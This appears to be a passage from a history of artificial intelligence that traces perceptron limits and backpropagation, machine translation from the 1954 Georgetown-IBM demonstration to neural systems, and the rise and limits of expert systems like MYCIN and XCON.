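The other famous result concerns connectedness, whether a figure is all in one piece. One example has three long horizontal bars, one above another. At each end, a short vertical stroke joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom bar. The figure is connected exactly when one stroke goes up and the other goes down, because if both go the same way, one bar is left unattached. This condition is exclusive-or again.

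If the bars are so long that no association unit receives points from both ends, the left end, the right end and the middle each contribute separately to the total. The totals for the two connected figures must then have the same sum as the totals for the two disconnected figures, because each pair contains each version of each end once. But no weights can make these sums equal and also classify all four figures correctly, because the connected figures must each reach the threshold θ, giving a sum of at least 2θ, and the disconnected figures must each fall short of it, giving a sum of less than 2θ.

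That argument assumes a limit on how far apart a unit's points may lie. Minsky and Papert also showed that even if the points could lie anywhere, units would need to receive more of them as the image grew. They put the number at many hundreds for a 100 by 100 grid. An ordinary serial program, by contrast, can test connectedness with very little memory.

David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people cannot see parity or connectedness at a glance either. The cover of *Perceptrons* shows two spiral figures, one connected and one not, and it is almost impossible to tell which is which without tracing them. Block's reply is fair if the aim is to model human perception, but it does not apply to a square that has moved across the image, which people recognise instantly and the simple perceptron does not.

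These theorems do not cover networks with more layers, and parity shows how much difference those layers make. The three-unit network in the table computes the parity of two points, and another copy can combine the answers from two such networks. For 400 points, 399 copies in nine levels are enough, and each unit has at most two inputs.

Minsky and Papert had proved that enlarging one design would fail, but they had no such proof for networks with many layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", called it an important problem to confirm or reject that judgement, and allowed that someone might discover a powerful theorem about learning in such networks.

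### Did one book end the research?

*Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of university course notes, gives the usual story that other researchers abandoned neural networks almost completely for over a decade because of how they read Minsky and Papert's book. Minsky encouraged this version in an interview published in 1981, saying that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book "put a stop to those".

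The dates do not fit very well, because Olazaran, who interviewed members of the main American groups in 1989, found that two of the three had given up by about 1966. One was Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University. In 1960 Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had published a learning rule that makes each correction proportional to the error, measured on the weighted sum before it passes the threshold. The rule worked for one layer, but Widrow recalled that his group "tried, and tried, and tried" to train more than one, and that he left neural networks largely because they never succeeded. The rule did well in adaptive antennas, and later in modems and equipment that removes echoes from telephone lines.

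The other group, at the Stanford Research Institute, had built Minos, the largest neural network machine of the period. Charles Rosen, who led the group, said that training more than one layer was the most critical problem and that they never solved it. When the money for Minos ran out, the group turned to symbolic AI and built the robot Shakey.

Minsky's arguments had circulated long before the book. He debated Rosenblatt at conferences from the late 1950s and published his doubts in 1961. He had consulted for Rosen's group, which then hired one of his students, Bertram Raphael, to teach it symbolic programming. Olazaran concludes that the criticism was already doing damage by the mid-1960s and that the book was the final push. That is plausible, but Widrow and Rosen both gave their own technical failure as the main reason. They were speaking more than twenty years later, when the missing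 piece was well known, and hindsight may have affected their memories. However, Hawkins and Rosenblatt had already identified the same gap in 1961 and 1962.

Limited funding also contributed to the stall. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admits that there was "some hostility" behind the book, and that he and Minsky thought neural networks were wasting research funds. According to Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, his office could offer a project about $40,000 or $50,000, while the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could spend hundreds of thousands or millions. ARPA backed symbolic AI and never funded Rosenblatt. From about 1965, American science budgets grew more slowly, and the military increasingly wanted research with direct uses.

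Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, doubted that ARPA's money would have rescued the perceptron. He thought a large machine would have been pointless at the time. The parity theorem supports his view for a larger machine of the same design, but funding more people to work on hidden layers might have helped.

A few researchers continued to work on neural networks, largely in isolation. Rosenblatt was still building a perceptron that would combine sight and hearing when he died in a sailing accident in 1971, and Stephen Grossberg, who had started in the late 1960s, continued through the 1970s.

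### Training the hidden units

The threshold made it hard to correct the weights leading to hidden units. Suppose the output is wrong because of one of these weights. A small change in that weight usually makes no difference, because the hidden unit stays on or off. When the unit does flip, the output may jump. Small changes therefore don't show which way to move the weight.

Backpropagation removes this obstacle by replacing the sharp threshold with a smooth curve. A common choice is 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), where z is the unit's total minus its threshold. The output rises gradually from 0 to 1 as z increases. Every small change in a weight now has a small effect on the answer, and we can calculate the size of that effect with calculus. With smooth units, the hand-built network for exclusive-or hardly distinguishes its cases. It gives 0.437 for the input (1, 0), which should give 1, and 0.424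 for (0, 0), which should give 0. One round of training on (1, 0) goes as follows.

1. Run the network forwards. The "or" unit gives 0.622, the "and" unit 0.378, and the output unit 0.437. The error is 1 − 0.437 = 0.563.
2. Multiply the error by the slope of the output unit's curve at that point, which is 0.437 × (1 − 0.437) = 0.246. The result, 0.139, is the output unit's correction signal.
3. Pass this signal back along each connection, multiplying it by the connection's weight and by the slope of the hidden unit's curve, which is 0.235 for both. The "or" unit gets 0.139 × 1 × 0.235 = 0.033. The "and" unit gets 0.139 × (−1) × 0.235 = −0.033.
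4. Change each weight by the signal at its receiving end times the value that came through the connection. The weight from input one to the "or" unit rises from 1 to 1.033, and the one from input one to the "and" unit falls from 1 to 0.967. The output unit's weights become 1.086 and −0.948. Thresholds move by the same signals in the opposite direction.

These changes raise the output for (1, 0) from 0.437 to 0.497. In practice, training starts from random weights and repeats the procedure over all four cases. The starting weights must be random because two hidden units with identical weights would receive identical corrections and always compute the same thing.

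In backpropagation, the backward pass takes roughly as much computation as the forward pass, however many weights the network has. Changing the weights one at a time to measure their effects would take a separate run for each, so a network with a million weights would need a million runs for a single round of corrections. Backpropagation therefore made training hidden layers both possible and efficient enough to do on a large scale.

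Several people found backpropagation independently. Engineers working on optimal control, including Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson, used its central calculation around 1960 to improve flight paths. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the general procedure for computer programs in 1970, without neural networks in mind. Paul Werbos described it in a Harvard thesis in 1974 and later proposed it for neural networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun each developed a version around 1985. The mathematics existed while perceptron researchers were stuck, but it was in fields they didn't follow.

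David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation famous in 1986. They had arrived at it by extending Widrow and Hoff's rule to hidden layers. One of their networks learned exclusive-or, and another used only two hidden units to learn whether a row of six inputs was symmetrical. A larger one learned facts about two family trees, such as who was whose aunt. They trained it on 100 of the 104 facts, and it got the other four right. Some of its hidden units came to represent a person's generation or branch of the family, although nobody had supplied these categories.

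The method had no guarantee like Rosenblatt's, because training could get stuck at a poor setting of the weights, though it seldom did in these experiments.

Hardware had not delayed such demonstrations. Papert reports that the exclusive-or network needed 2,232 presentations of an example. At about 100 arithmetic operations per presentation, that comes to about 220,000 operations, which the IBM 704 used in Rosenblatt's 1958 demonstration could have done in about a minute. By the test of holding the method fixed, this was a conceptual advance, because no number of extra units of the old kind could have done what the new method did with a modest calculation.

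### The reply of 1988

Minsky and Papert reissued *Perceptrons* in 1988 with a new prologue and epilogue, arguing that little of significance had changed since 1969. The new experiments were tiny, they said, and nobody had shown how training time would grow as problems got larger. In an essay that year, Papert asked whether one should be more impressed that the exclusive-or network learned at all or that it learned "so slowly and laboriously". He thought that researchers were making claims about the whole mind from experiments with a handful of units, and that talk of powerful new networks was "seriously exaggerated". In *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child*, published in The Scientist, he conceded that neural networks had replaced the older kind of AI as the field's favourite.

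The reply's forecast was wrong, because networks trained by backpropagation later grew enormously and took over most of the field. But its criticism of the evidence available in 1988 was reasonable. Results on four input patterns and two family trees could not show how well the method would work on photographs or speech. Anyone who was sure it would succeed turned out to be right, but was committing the first-step fallacy.

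Minsky and Papert's suspicion was correct for some versions of parity. Later proofs show that when the answer depends on the parity of an unknown subset of many inputs, training by small corrections can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, even though a network with the right weights exists. A network that takes account of all but one of the relevant inputs still does no better than chance, so training has nothing to guide it towards the solution. Photographs and speech are easier to learn. A network that has picked up a few useful features of an image already guesses better than one that has none, and training can build on that.

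## What did machine translation need after its first success?

On 7 January 1954, four years before Rosenblatt showed reporters his simulated perceptron, the press saw a demonstration of machine translation at IBM's headquarters in New York. An operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a computer, which printed them in English. It translated "Mi pyeryedayem mislyi posryedstvom ryechi" as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." In *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, Hutchins (2004) thinks that machine translation has probably never had wider or more influential publicity.

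IBM ran the demonstration with Georgetown University, where Léon Dostert headed an institute of languages. Dostert had been Eisenhower's wartime interpreter and set up the simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials. He went to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic and came back convinced that the field needed a practical demonstration. His colleague Paul Garvin, a linguist, worked out the translation rules.

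### Six rules and 250 words

The program's glossary held 250 Russian words, stems and endings, each with at most two English equivalents. Number codes attached to the entries told the program which of six rules to apply. Given "vyelyichyina ugla", which means "magnitude of angle", it worked like this:

1. *Vyelyichyina* has a single equivalent, "magnitude", and the program prints it.
2. The glossary has no entry for *ugla*, so the program splits it into the stem *ugl-* and the ending *-a*. The stem can mean "coal" or "angle". Its code sends the program to the next item, and the ending *-a* carries the code for "angle". The ending *-ya* would have given "coal".
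3. The ending itself stands for either "of" or nothing. The program checks for a preceding item that would make "of" unnecessary, finds none, and puts "of" in front of "angle".

Garvin (1967), in *The Georgetown-IBM Experiment of 1954*, explained that the rules could only examine the item immediately to the left or right, choose between two possible translations, and swap two neighbouring items. Where choosing correctly would have needed another rule, he put the translation that suited the test sentences into the glossary.

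The sentences also suited the rules. There were no negatives, questions or second clauses, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Most of the sixty or so sentences were about organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They produce alcohol out of potatoes" and "They produce starch out of potatoes." About twenty dealt with politics, law, military affairs and other general subjects, and the journalists liked these best. Garvin maintained that the program could handle any new sentence within its specifications once the words were in the glossary. Hutchins accepts this for the chemistry sentences, but says that the glossary entries for the general ones were made specially for the demonstration. The general sentences were therefore weaker evidence that the program could translate new ones.

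Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported Dostert's estimate that translating scientific and technical literature in general might take as many as a hundred rules. Another newspaper put the figure at a hundred rules for 20,000 words, and a third quoted Dostert as saying that translation in important fields might be achieved in "five, perhaps three, years". This was a plan to scale the method, with about 17 times as many rules and 80 times as many words. It is also a clear example of the first-step fallacy, since nobody had shown that the remaining problems were of the same kind as those already solved.

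The Georgetown researchers never carried out the plan. They got no official money until June 1956, when the National Science Foundation passed on funds from the Central Intelligence Agency. A team of more than twenty studied the 1954 codes for a few months and decided not to continue with them. The program had no categories for nouns, verbs or clauses, so it gave them little to build on. The team split into four groups with rival methods, most of which analysed the grammar of whole sentences.

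### A box in a pen

Bar-Hillel, who had organised the 1952 conference, concluded by the end of the decade that good translation without human help was not feasible. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) gave the example of a boy called John who looks for his toy box and finally finds it, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Every reader picks the second meaning, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do so.

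Grammar doesn't help, because the sentence has the same structure on both readings. He argued that the surrounding words would not be enough either. In "The pen was in the inkstand", the pen is a writing pen, and in "The inkstand was in the pen", it is a playpen. The two sentences contain exactly the same words, so a program that only checks which words occur near "pen" must give it the same meaning in both and get one of them wrong. A reader gets both right by knowing roughly how big inkstands, playpens and writing pens are.

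Bar-Hillel was arguing against Warren Weaver, a mathematician whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research. Weaver had suggested that a word's meaning becomes clear from enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel agreed that this is true for intelligent readers, but they also use their own knowledge, and a computer had none.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that someone could give the computer this knowledge. He called such a "universal encyclopedia" utterly chimerical, because what people know is in a sense infinite. Anyone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People don't store all these facts but infer them when they need them. He admitted that a machine could conceivably make the same inferences, but said that nobody had a serious proposal for getting it to make them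 in the right circumstances. This is a much weaker and safer claim than the one about imaginable programs.

He also warned against judging progress by how many combinations of meanings a program eliminates, because the words it leaves unsettled are the hard ones. The possible meanings of the words in a twenty-word Russian sentence might combine in tens of thousands of ways. If a program settles all but four words, and each of those has three possible renderings, only 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 combinations remain, which makes the job look almost finished. He estimated that the best methods of the time left at least five or six words unsettled in a sentence from a scientific article.

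Bar-Hillel didn't know how often sentences like the one about the box occurred, and was willing to believe that a whole scientific article might contain none. But as long as they sometimes occurred, a person would have to check the output, so he recommended systems in which people and machines shared the work. Bar-Hillel (1962) counted himself among a growing minority who thought that unaided machines would never translate nearly as well as qualified people, and described a feeling that the field could not get out of its impasse "without a radical change in the whole approach".

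### What ALPAC measured

The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had supported this research for about a decade when, in 1964, they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its report, ALPAC (1966), printed samples from four systems that had translated the same Russian article on space biology. In a list of plants that included wheat and beans, two systems gave "onion/bow", because the Russian word can mean either. One turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets", and another turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". These mistakes are shallower than Bar-Hillel's example. The wheat and beans, for instance, are enough to show that the Russian word means "onion".

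The committee used a test of how well people read the US Air Force's machine translations, some of which human editors had corrected. The figures show how much worse these readers did than readers of ordinary human translations.

| Text | Accuracy | Speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, unedited | 10% | 21% | 29% |
| Physics, edited | 3% | 11% | 13% |
| Earth sciences, unedited | 16% | 21% | 25% |
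| Earth sciences, edited | 5% | 11% | 23% |

The psychologist John Carroll, a member of the committee, ran a second experiment. Eighteen Harvard students who knew no Russian rated sentences for intelligibility from 1 to 9, where 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. The students were not told which translation each sentence came from. Three human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and three machine translations averaged 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73.

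Two counts of editors' corrections show that much of the trouble was more ordinary than working out which kind of pen a box is in. In four articles that IBM examined, 458 of 1,252 corrections, or 37 per cent, concerned words with more than one meaning. In a larger count of 7,573 corrections, more than a third supplied missing words, and over half of these were articles such as "the", which Russian lacks.

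Editing fixed many of the errors, but edited machine translations cost the Air Force $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for work by outside contractors. The committee also found no shortage of translators. It saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" and recommended that the government support computational linguistics as a science and pay for practical aids to human translators. A West German agency had already tested one such aid, a computer-made glossary of the technical terms in a particular document. Translators without it needed 66 per cent more time on average.

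The report said that the sentences translated in 1954 read better than machine output from ten years later. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that the 1954 demonstration used a few chosen sentences, while the later systems translated text that nobody had prepared. He is right that the comparison doesn't show the systems had become worse, but it does show how little the demonstration had revealed about translating ordinary text. In a letter printed with the report, Pierce similarly wrote that miniature models of language had been "seriously deceptive" and that researchers would encounter the real problems only with larger grammars, dictionaries and collections of text.

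According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American government funding for machine translation for about twenty years. The decline had already begun by then. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had closed in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown's had received no money after 1963. The University of Texas project continued until 1975. Hutchins also doubts the committee's widely repeated figure of $20 million for government spending over ten years, and puts American spending on translation research itself nearer $12 million or $13 million.

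### Learning from paired texts

Weaver had also suggested attacking translation with statistics, and a group at IBM tried this four decades later. *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990) argued that the real obstacles had been weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text, not theoretical objections. By 1990 computers were 100,000 times faster than in 1950, and the Canadian parliament could supply its proceedings in both English and French. The group extracted about three million matching sentence pairs from them.

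Given a French sentence F, their program looks for the English sentence E with the highest value of

P(E) × P(F | E)

The first factor is the probability that someone would write E at all, which the program estimates from English text by counting how often words follow one another. The second is the probability that a translator who started with E would produce F. The first factor mainly helps with word order and the second with word choice. To test how well such counts capture word order, the group shuffled the words of 38 short English sentences and had a program put them in the most probable order, estimating each word's probability from the two words before it. The program restored 24 sentences exactly and kept the meaning of eight more.

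Estimating P(F | E) is harder, because the parliamentary records don't show which French word goes with which English one. The program starts by treating all pairings as equally likely and then improves its estimates in rounds. Two sentence pairs, "the dog" with *le chien* and "the cat" with *le chat*, are enough to illustrate a simplified version that ignores word order.

1. The program divides each French word equally between the two English words in its pair. "The" gets half a count for *le* from each pair, so one in all, and half a count each for *chien* and *chat*. "Dog" gets half a count for *le* and half for *chien*.
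2. It turns the counts into probabilities. "The" produces *le* with probability 0.5 and *chien* with 0.25, while "dog" produces *chien* with 0.5.
3. It divides the words again, now in proportion to these probabilities. "Dog" gets two thirds of *chien* and "the" gets one third. The new counts raise the probability that "dog" produces *chien* to 0.57, and the probability that "the" produces *le* to 0.6.

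Further rounds push both towards 1. Starting with no information about either language, the full program learned from 40,000 sentence pairs that "the" usually becomes *le* or *la*. It also learned that "hear" becomes *bravo* with a probability of 99 per cent, because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!". A linguist is unlikely to have thought of that rule, which would produce wrong translations in a text about hearing tests.

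With a vocabulary of 1,000 English words, the program at first produced reasonable English for just 48 per cent of 73 new French sentences. But it had used only about one per cent of the available sentence pairs, and it could use the rest without anyone writing more rules.

Bar-Hillel had been unsympathetic to this approach. His 1960 survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, to which he attached his argument about the box, had a section on the overestimation of statistics. Yet the IBM work was the kind of radical change in the whole approach that he had thought necessary, because the program learned to translate from examples. The change also depended on scale. The central idea was forty years old, and researchers could not have put it into practice without fast computers and millions of translated sentences.

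### More text, then neural networks

The factor P(E) was the easier part to scale because it needs only text in the target language, not translations. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) described how Google trained models of word sequences on up to two trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks), which gave up to 300 billion different sequences. If a sequence doesn't appear in the training text, its probability has to be estimated from shorter ones. Brants and colleagues did this with a crude method they called Stupid Backoff, and found that it came close to the quality of a more careful method as the amount of text grew.

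More text helped translation too, but the gains were limited. In 2014, researchers built a word-sequence model from 975 billion tokens of web text. Adding such models improved translations into several languages by 0.5 to 1.4 points on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones on a scale from 0 to 100.

Bar-Hillel's sentence helps to show the difficulty. If a model assesses each word using only the previous two, its context for "pen" is just "in the", so it cannot distinguish a box in a pen from ink in a pen. A model that uses the previous four words could do so, if both sequences had occurred often enough in its text. But 20,000 words can form about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> five-word sequences, and most sensible ones will never appear in any collection. The model also treats every word as a separate item, so an example containing "box" doesn't help it with "crate". Brown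 and colleagues had noticed this weakness in 1990, when their program could not use what it had learned about *va* to help with *vont*, another form of the same verb.

Neural translation, which became practical around 2014, represents each word as a list of numbers that the network adjusts during training. Words used in similar ways end up with similar numbers, so what the network learns about one helps it translate the others. The network produces the translation one word at a time, using the whole source sentence and the words it has already produced. Since 2017 most such systems have used a design called the transformer.

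*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared neural systems with phrase-based ones, which descend from IBM's method and translate short groups of words as units. The neural systems did worse with little training data and better with a lot. They also handled unfamiliar subjects badly, sometimes producing fluent sentences that had lost the meaning of the original.

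Suppose that with a small amount of text, a new method makes four times as many errors as an old one. Suppose also that as the amount of text N grows, the new method's errors fall in proportion to N<sup>−0.3</sup> and the old method's in proportion to N<sup>−0.1</sup>. The two methods make equally many errors at about 1,000 times as much text. At a million times as much, the new method makes a quarter as many errors as the old one, even though a comparison at the start would have favored the old one.

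The amount of data neural translation needs to overtake phrase-based translation also depends on how well the neural system is tuned. *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reported that a neural system with carefully chosen settings beat a phrase-based one on German and English with far less data than earlier work had suggested was necessary. Earlier neural systems had seemed to need more data partly because they were poorly tuned.

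### Could anyone supply the knowledge?

Bar-Hillel was right about the programs of his day. The Georgetown team abandoned the 1954 codes, and the more elaborate systems that followed still needed human editors. But his explanation covers only part of the failure, because many of the errors in ALPAC's samples did not involve knowledge of the world.

Bar-Hillel's claim about imaginable programs has proved wrong. Large language models, neural networks that learn mainly by predicting text, readily translate the passage about John's toy box. That is weak evidence by itself, because the passage has been in print since 1960 and commentators have explained the answer many times. But the models also handle many new sentences that use unfamiliar objects and reverse which one contains the other, a fairer test because a model cannot pass it by remembering the example or associating "pen" with "box".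 Bar-Hillel had considered only knowledge that people would have to write down or derive by explicit inference. Ordinary text contains much indirect evidence about the sizes of things, and a network can learn from it without anyone listing the facts.

Whether machines can do without a human editor is a harder question. By Bar-Hillel's estimate of five unsettled words per sentence, an article of 200 sentences contains 1,000 such words. A system that gets 99 per cent of them right still makes ten mistakes, and one that gets 99.9 per cent right makes one. Human translators make mistakes too, and even the careful published translation in Carroll's experiment averaged 8.30 out of 9. Comparing a machine with a qualified translator therefore requires measuring how often each makes mistakes and how serious they are, which a single difficult sentence cannot show.

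The answer may also differ by language. Few language pairs have anything like the Canadian parliamentary records, and many languages have little written text of any kind. A model that has learned about playpens from English might not need to learn about them again in another language, but it still has to learn that language's words and grammar from whatever text exists.

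## Why did expert systems stop short, and would more knowledge have helped?

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had thought it hopeless to give a computer everything readers know about the world. In the mid-1960s a group at Stanford University began a much smaller version of this, writing down what specialists know about one narrow subject. Their program DENDRAL worked out the structure of unknown organic molecules from the fragments an instrument had broken them into. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes it as the first AI program to emphasise specialised knowledge over general methods of problem solving. The General Problem Solver had done little until someone added knowledge of the subject. Edward Feigenbaum, who started DENDRAL with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, concluded that such knowledge was the important part.

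An expert system of this kind has a knowledge base, which holds facts and if-then rules about the subject, and an inference engine, which applies them. Because the two are separate, a builder can in principle add a rule without changing the rest of the program.

### How MYCIN chained its rules

MYCIN advised doctors on drugs for serious infections. Edward Shortliffe, a medical student at Stanford, built it in the 1970s with physicians and computer scientists. The program starts from a goal and works backwards to the facts it needs, a method known as backward chaining. The rules in Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, give a short example:

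1. The top rule recommends drugs if the patient has an organism that requires therapy. MYCIN has to establish whether there is one.
2. By a second rule, an organism requires therapy if it is associated with significant disease. MYCIN now has to establish whether the organism is significant.
3. By a third rule, an organism is probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile.
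4. No rule supplies the place that the sample came from, so MYCIN asks the doctor. If the answer is a sterile site, the third rule applies, then the second, and the first condition of the top rule is met.

Most medical evidence is uncertain, so MYCIN attaches a number between −1 and 1, called a certainty factor, to each conclusion. One rule says that if an organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard stain), is rod-shaped and grows in air, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that it belongs to a family of gut bacteria. Suppose the doctor is certain of the stain (1.0), fairly sure of the shape (0.8) and less sure that the organism grows in air (0.6). MYCIN multiplies the lowest of these three numbers by the strength of the rule, which gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If another rule supports the same conclusion with strength 0.5, MYCIN adds half of the difference between 0.48 and 1, which raises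 the total to 0.74.

### A blind test against physicians

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose the cases from the records of a county hospital. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. Eight outside specialists then rated these prescriptions and the treatment the patients had actually received, without knowing that one prescriber was a computer.

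| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to a majority |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 of 10 |
| Five Stanford specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, far too few to show that it was better, but the result does support the claim that it prescribed about as well as specialists. It also covered every organism that drugs could have treated, whereas the student missed three. In all three cases where MYCIN did not win a majority of the raters, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and many raters wanted a second drug or a different combination.

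The builders first wrote MYCIN for blood infections and extended it to meningitis by adding rules. It had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Adding hand-written knowledge therefore worked as the builders had hoped, within a narrow subject. But in the test, MYCIN started from a summary that a person had prepared after other people had examined the patient and decided which findings were worth recording. MYCIN never went into routine clinical use, and Yu and colleagues left open what it would cost, whether doctors would accept it, and what its legal position would be.

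### R1 and its 6,200 rules

The best evidence that such systems could pay came from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a leading maker of minicomputers. Its customers ordered VAX computers as collections of parts, and the orders were often incomplete or inconsistent. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program, R1, to correct them, and DEC later called it XCON. McDermott writes in *The Formative Years* that R1 worked out which parts to add or replace and diagrammed how the 90 or so components of a typical system fitted together. DEC's factories used it regularly from January 1980.

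Time's *Technology* reported that XCON configured almost every DEC computer and saved the company $25 million a year. A textbook that Muehlhauser quotes estimates the savings at $40 million a year by 1986. It also reports that the chemical company DuPont had about 100 expert systems in use and saved $10 million a year, or about $100,000 per system. Most expert systems that worked probably saved an amount closer to DuPont's average than to XCON's total.

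DEC also found that a large rule base needs constant maintenance. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 60 rules a week. The changes came mostly from the products. Wright (1993) reports DEC's estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of what R1 had to represent about them changed each year, so a correct rule could be out of date within months.

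Each change became harder as the system grew. A new rule that adds a cabinet to an order can trigger older rules about cables and power supplies that nobody had in mind when writing it. With 200 rules, there are 19,900 pairs of rules that could interfere with each other, and with 6,200 there are about 19 million. Most pairs never interact, but someone has to know which ones do. DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, largely to give the rules a structure that people could follow.

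A History of AI's *Someone Said This Would Happen* states that XCON eventually needed 59 technical staff and still couldn't keep up with the product line. In 1987, Soloway and colleagues called its performance satisfactory but worried about how hard it was to change. Even at $100,000 a year each, 59 people would cost under $6 million, well below either estimate of the savings, so XCON was worth its upkeep to DEC. A company with a tenth of the orders and the same variety of products would have needed nearly as many rule changes for a tenth of the benefit.

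### What two governments hoped for

Muehlhauser's study of past predictions found that most forecasts of the 1980s were about useful systems for narrow jobs. XCON easily met that standard. Two government programmes had more ambitious goals.

Japan's Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to 1992, aimed to build computers that would make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second, converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, and translate with a vocabulary of 100,000 words at 90 per cent accuracy. The project spent about $400 million and built parallel computers with hundreds of processors that made more than 100 million inferences a second. It did not achieve its goals for conversation, vision or translation. Ordinary computers had become so fast that few companies wanted special ones for logic, and in 1992 the Japanese government offered the project's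 software free to anyone.

This came close to testing whether a lack of speed had held symbolic AI back. The machines reached the lower end of the speed target without achieving the abilities that the speed was meant to support. But the project never built the enormous knowledge bases it had planned, so it provided little evidence about whether knowledge was the missing resource.

The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, launched in 1983 by the Defense Department's research agency, by then called DARPA, which spent about a billion dollars on it over ten years. Its three showpieces were a vehicle that would drive itself across country, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles. DARPA's plan for scaling up expert systems was unusually exact for the period. Its planners estimated that the vehicle would need about 6,500 rules, firing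 at about 7,000 a second, when expert systems of the time had around 2,000 rules and fired perhaps 100 a second.

In 1985 the test vehicle followed about a kilometre of road at a slow walking pace. Later runs were faster, but shadows and changes in the light disrupted its vision system, and DARPA ended the project around 1988. The pilot's assistant never got beyond simulators and demonstrations, though the Pacific Fleet did use a program for reassigning ships. In 2005, five driverless cars finished a 132-mile desert course in a race that DARPA organised. Nobody had reached that goal by writing thousands of rules about what a road looks like. The winner, from Stanford, combined laser sensors and satellite positioning with software that had learned from examples which ground was safe to drive on. Much faster computers also helped.

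### The warning of 1984

Experienced researchers saw trouble coming while AI was still attracting plenty of money. At the main American AI conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale University (no relation to the McDermott who wrote R1) chaired a discussion later published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). He asked the audience to imagine that within five years the autonomous vehicles would not run, the Fifth Generation would come to nothing, every new company would fail, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the word AI. Some people were already calling this scenario an "AI winter". McDermott did not think even a milder version was very likely.

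The panel disagreed about what would happen when customers were disappointed. Roger Schank, also of Yale, expected company presidents who had spent millions on AI groups to complain to senior defence officials. He said many of those groups consisted of people who had read an AI book. John McDermott thought disappointed customers would become better informed and carry on. Ron Ohlander of DARPA predicted many failures and a shakeout among the makers of AI computers and expert systems, but enough successes for government funding to continue.

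Someone in the audience then asked for examples of successful expert systems other than R1. John McDermott named several but said he didn't know how much they were used or how much money they saved.

B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University came closest to a technical diagnosis. He said people were looking at a few systems and extrapolating that "all it takes is more of the same", perhaps 30,000 rules on a faster machine. That extrapolation is the second premise of the first-step fallacy. The hard part, he said, was analysing what kind of knowledge a problem needs, which some people could do with the available tools and others could not. He still expected an "AI dusk" rather than a winter.

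The worst case came true only partly, although A History of AI claims that it came true almost exactly, and in three years instead of five. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, companies closed AI groups, and researchers avoided calling their work AI. But the Japanese project ran its full term, the Strategic Computing Initiative lasted into the 1990s, and firms kept many of the systems that were worth their cost. Ohlander correctly predicted the shakeout, but he was too confident about funding.

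### Where the method itself failed

John McCarthy described a clear case of brittleness in 1984. If a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would have died of dehydration long before the course ended. MYCIN had no rules about what happens to untreated patients, and no way to detect that it lacked them. In 1975 it could use 65 facts about patients, samples, organisms and drugs. Shortliffe called it a dubious assumption that these included everything medically relevant.

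Adding a rule about cholera fixes that case but not the next gap, which somebody has to discover first, perhaps by seeing a bad recommendation. A specialist who faces a similar gap relies on general knowledge of what keeps people alive.

Getting the rules out of people was slow, too. The physicians on the MYCIN project stated rules at meetings, Shortliffe quickly produced a version of the program that showed the consequences, and the physicians then corrected what they had said. This cycle could go on for years, because experts often recognise the right answer without being able to give the rule that leads to it. By the end of the 1980s many researchers regarded this "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" as the main obstacle to expert systems.

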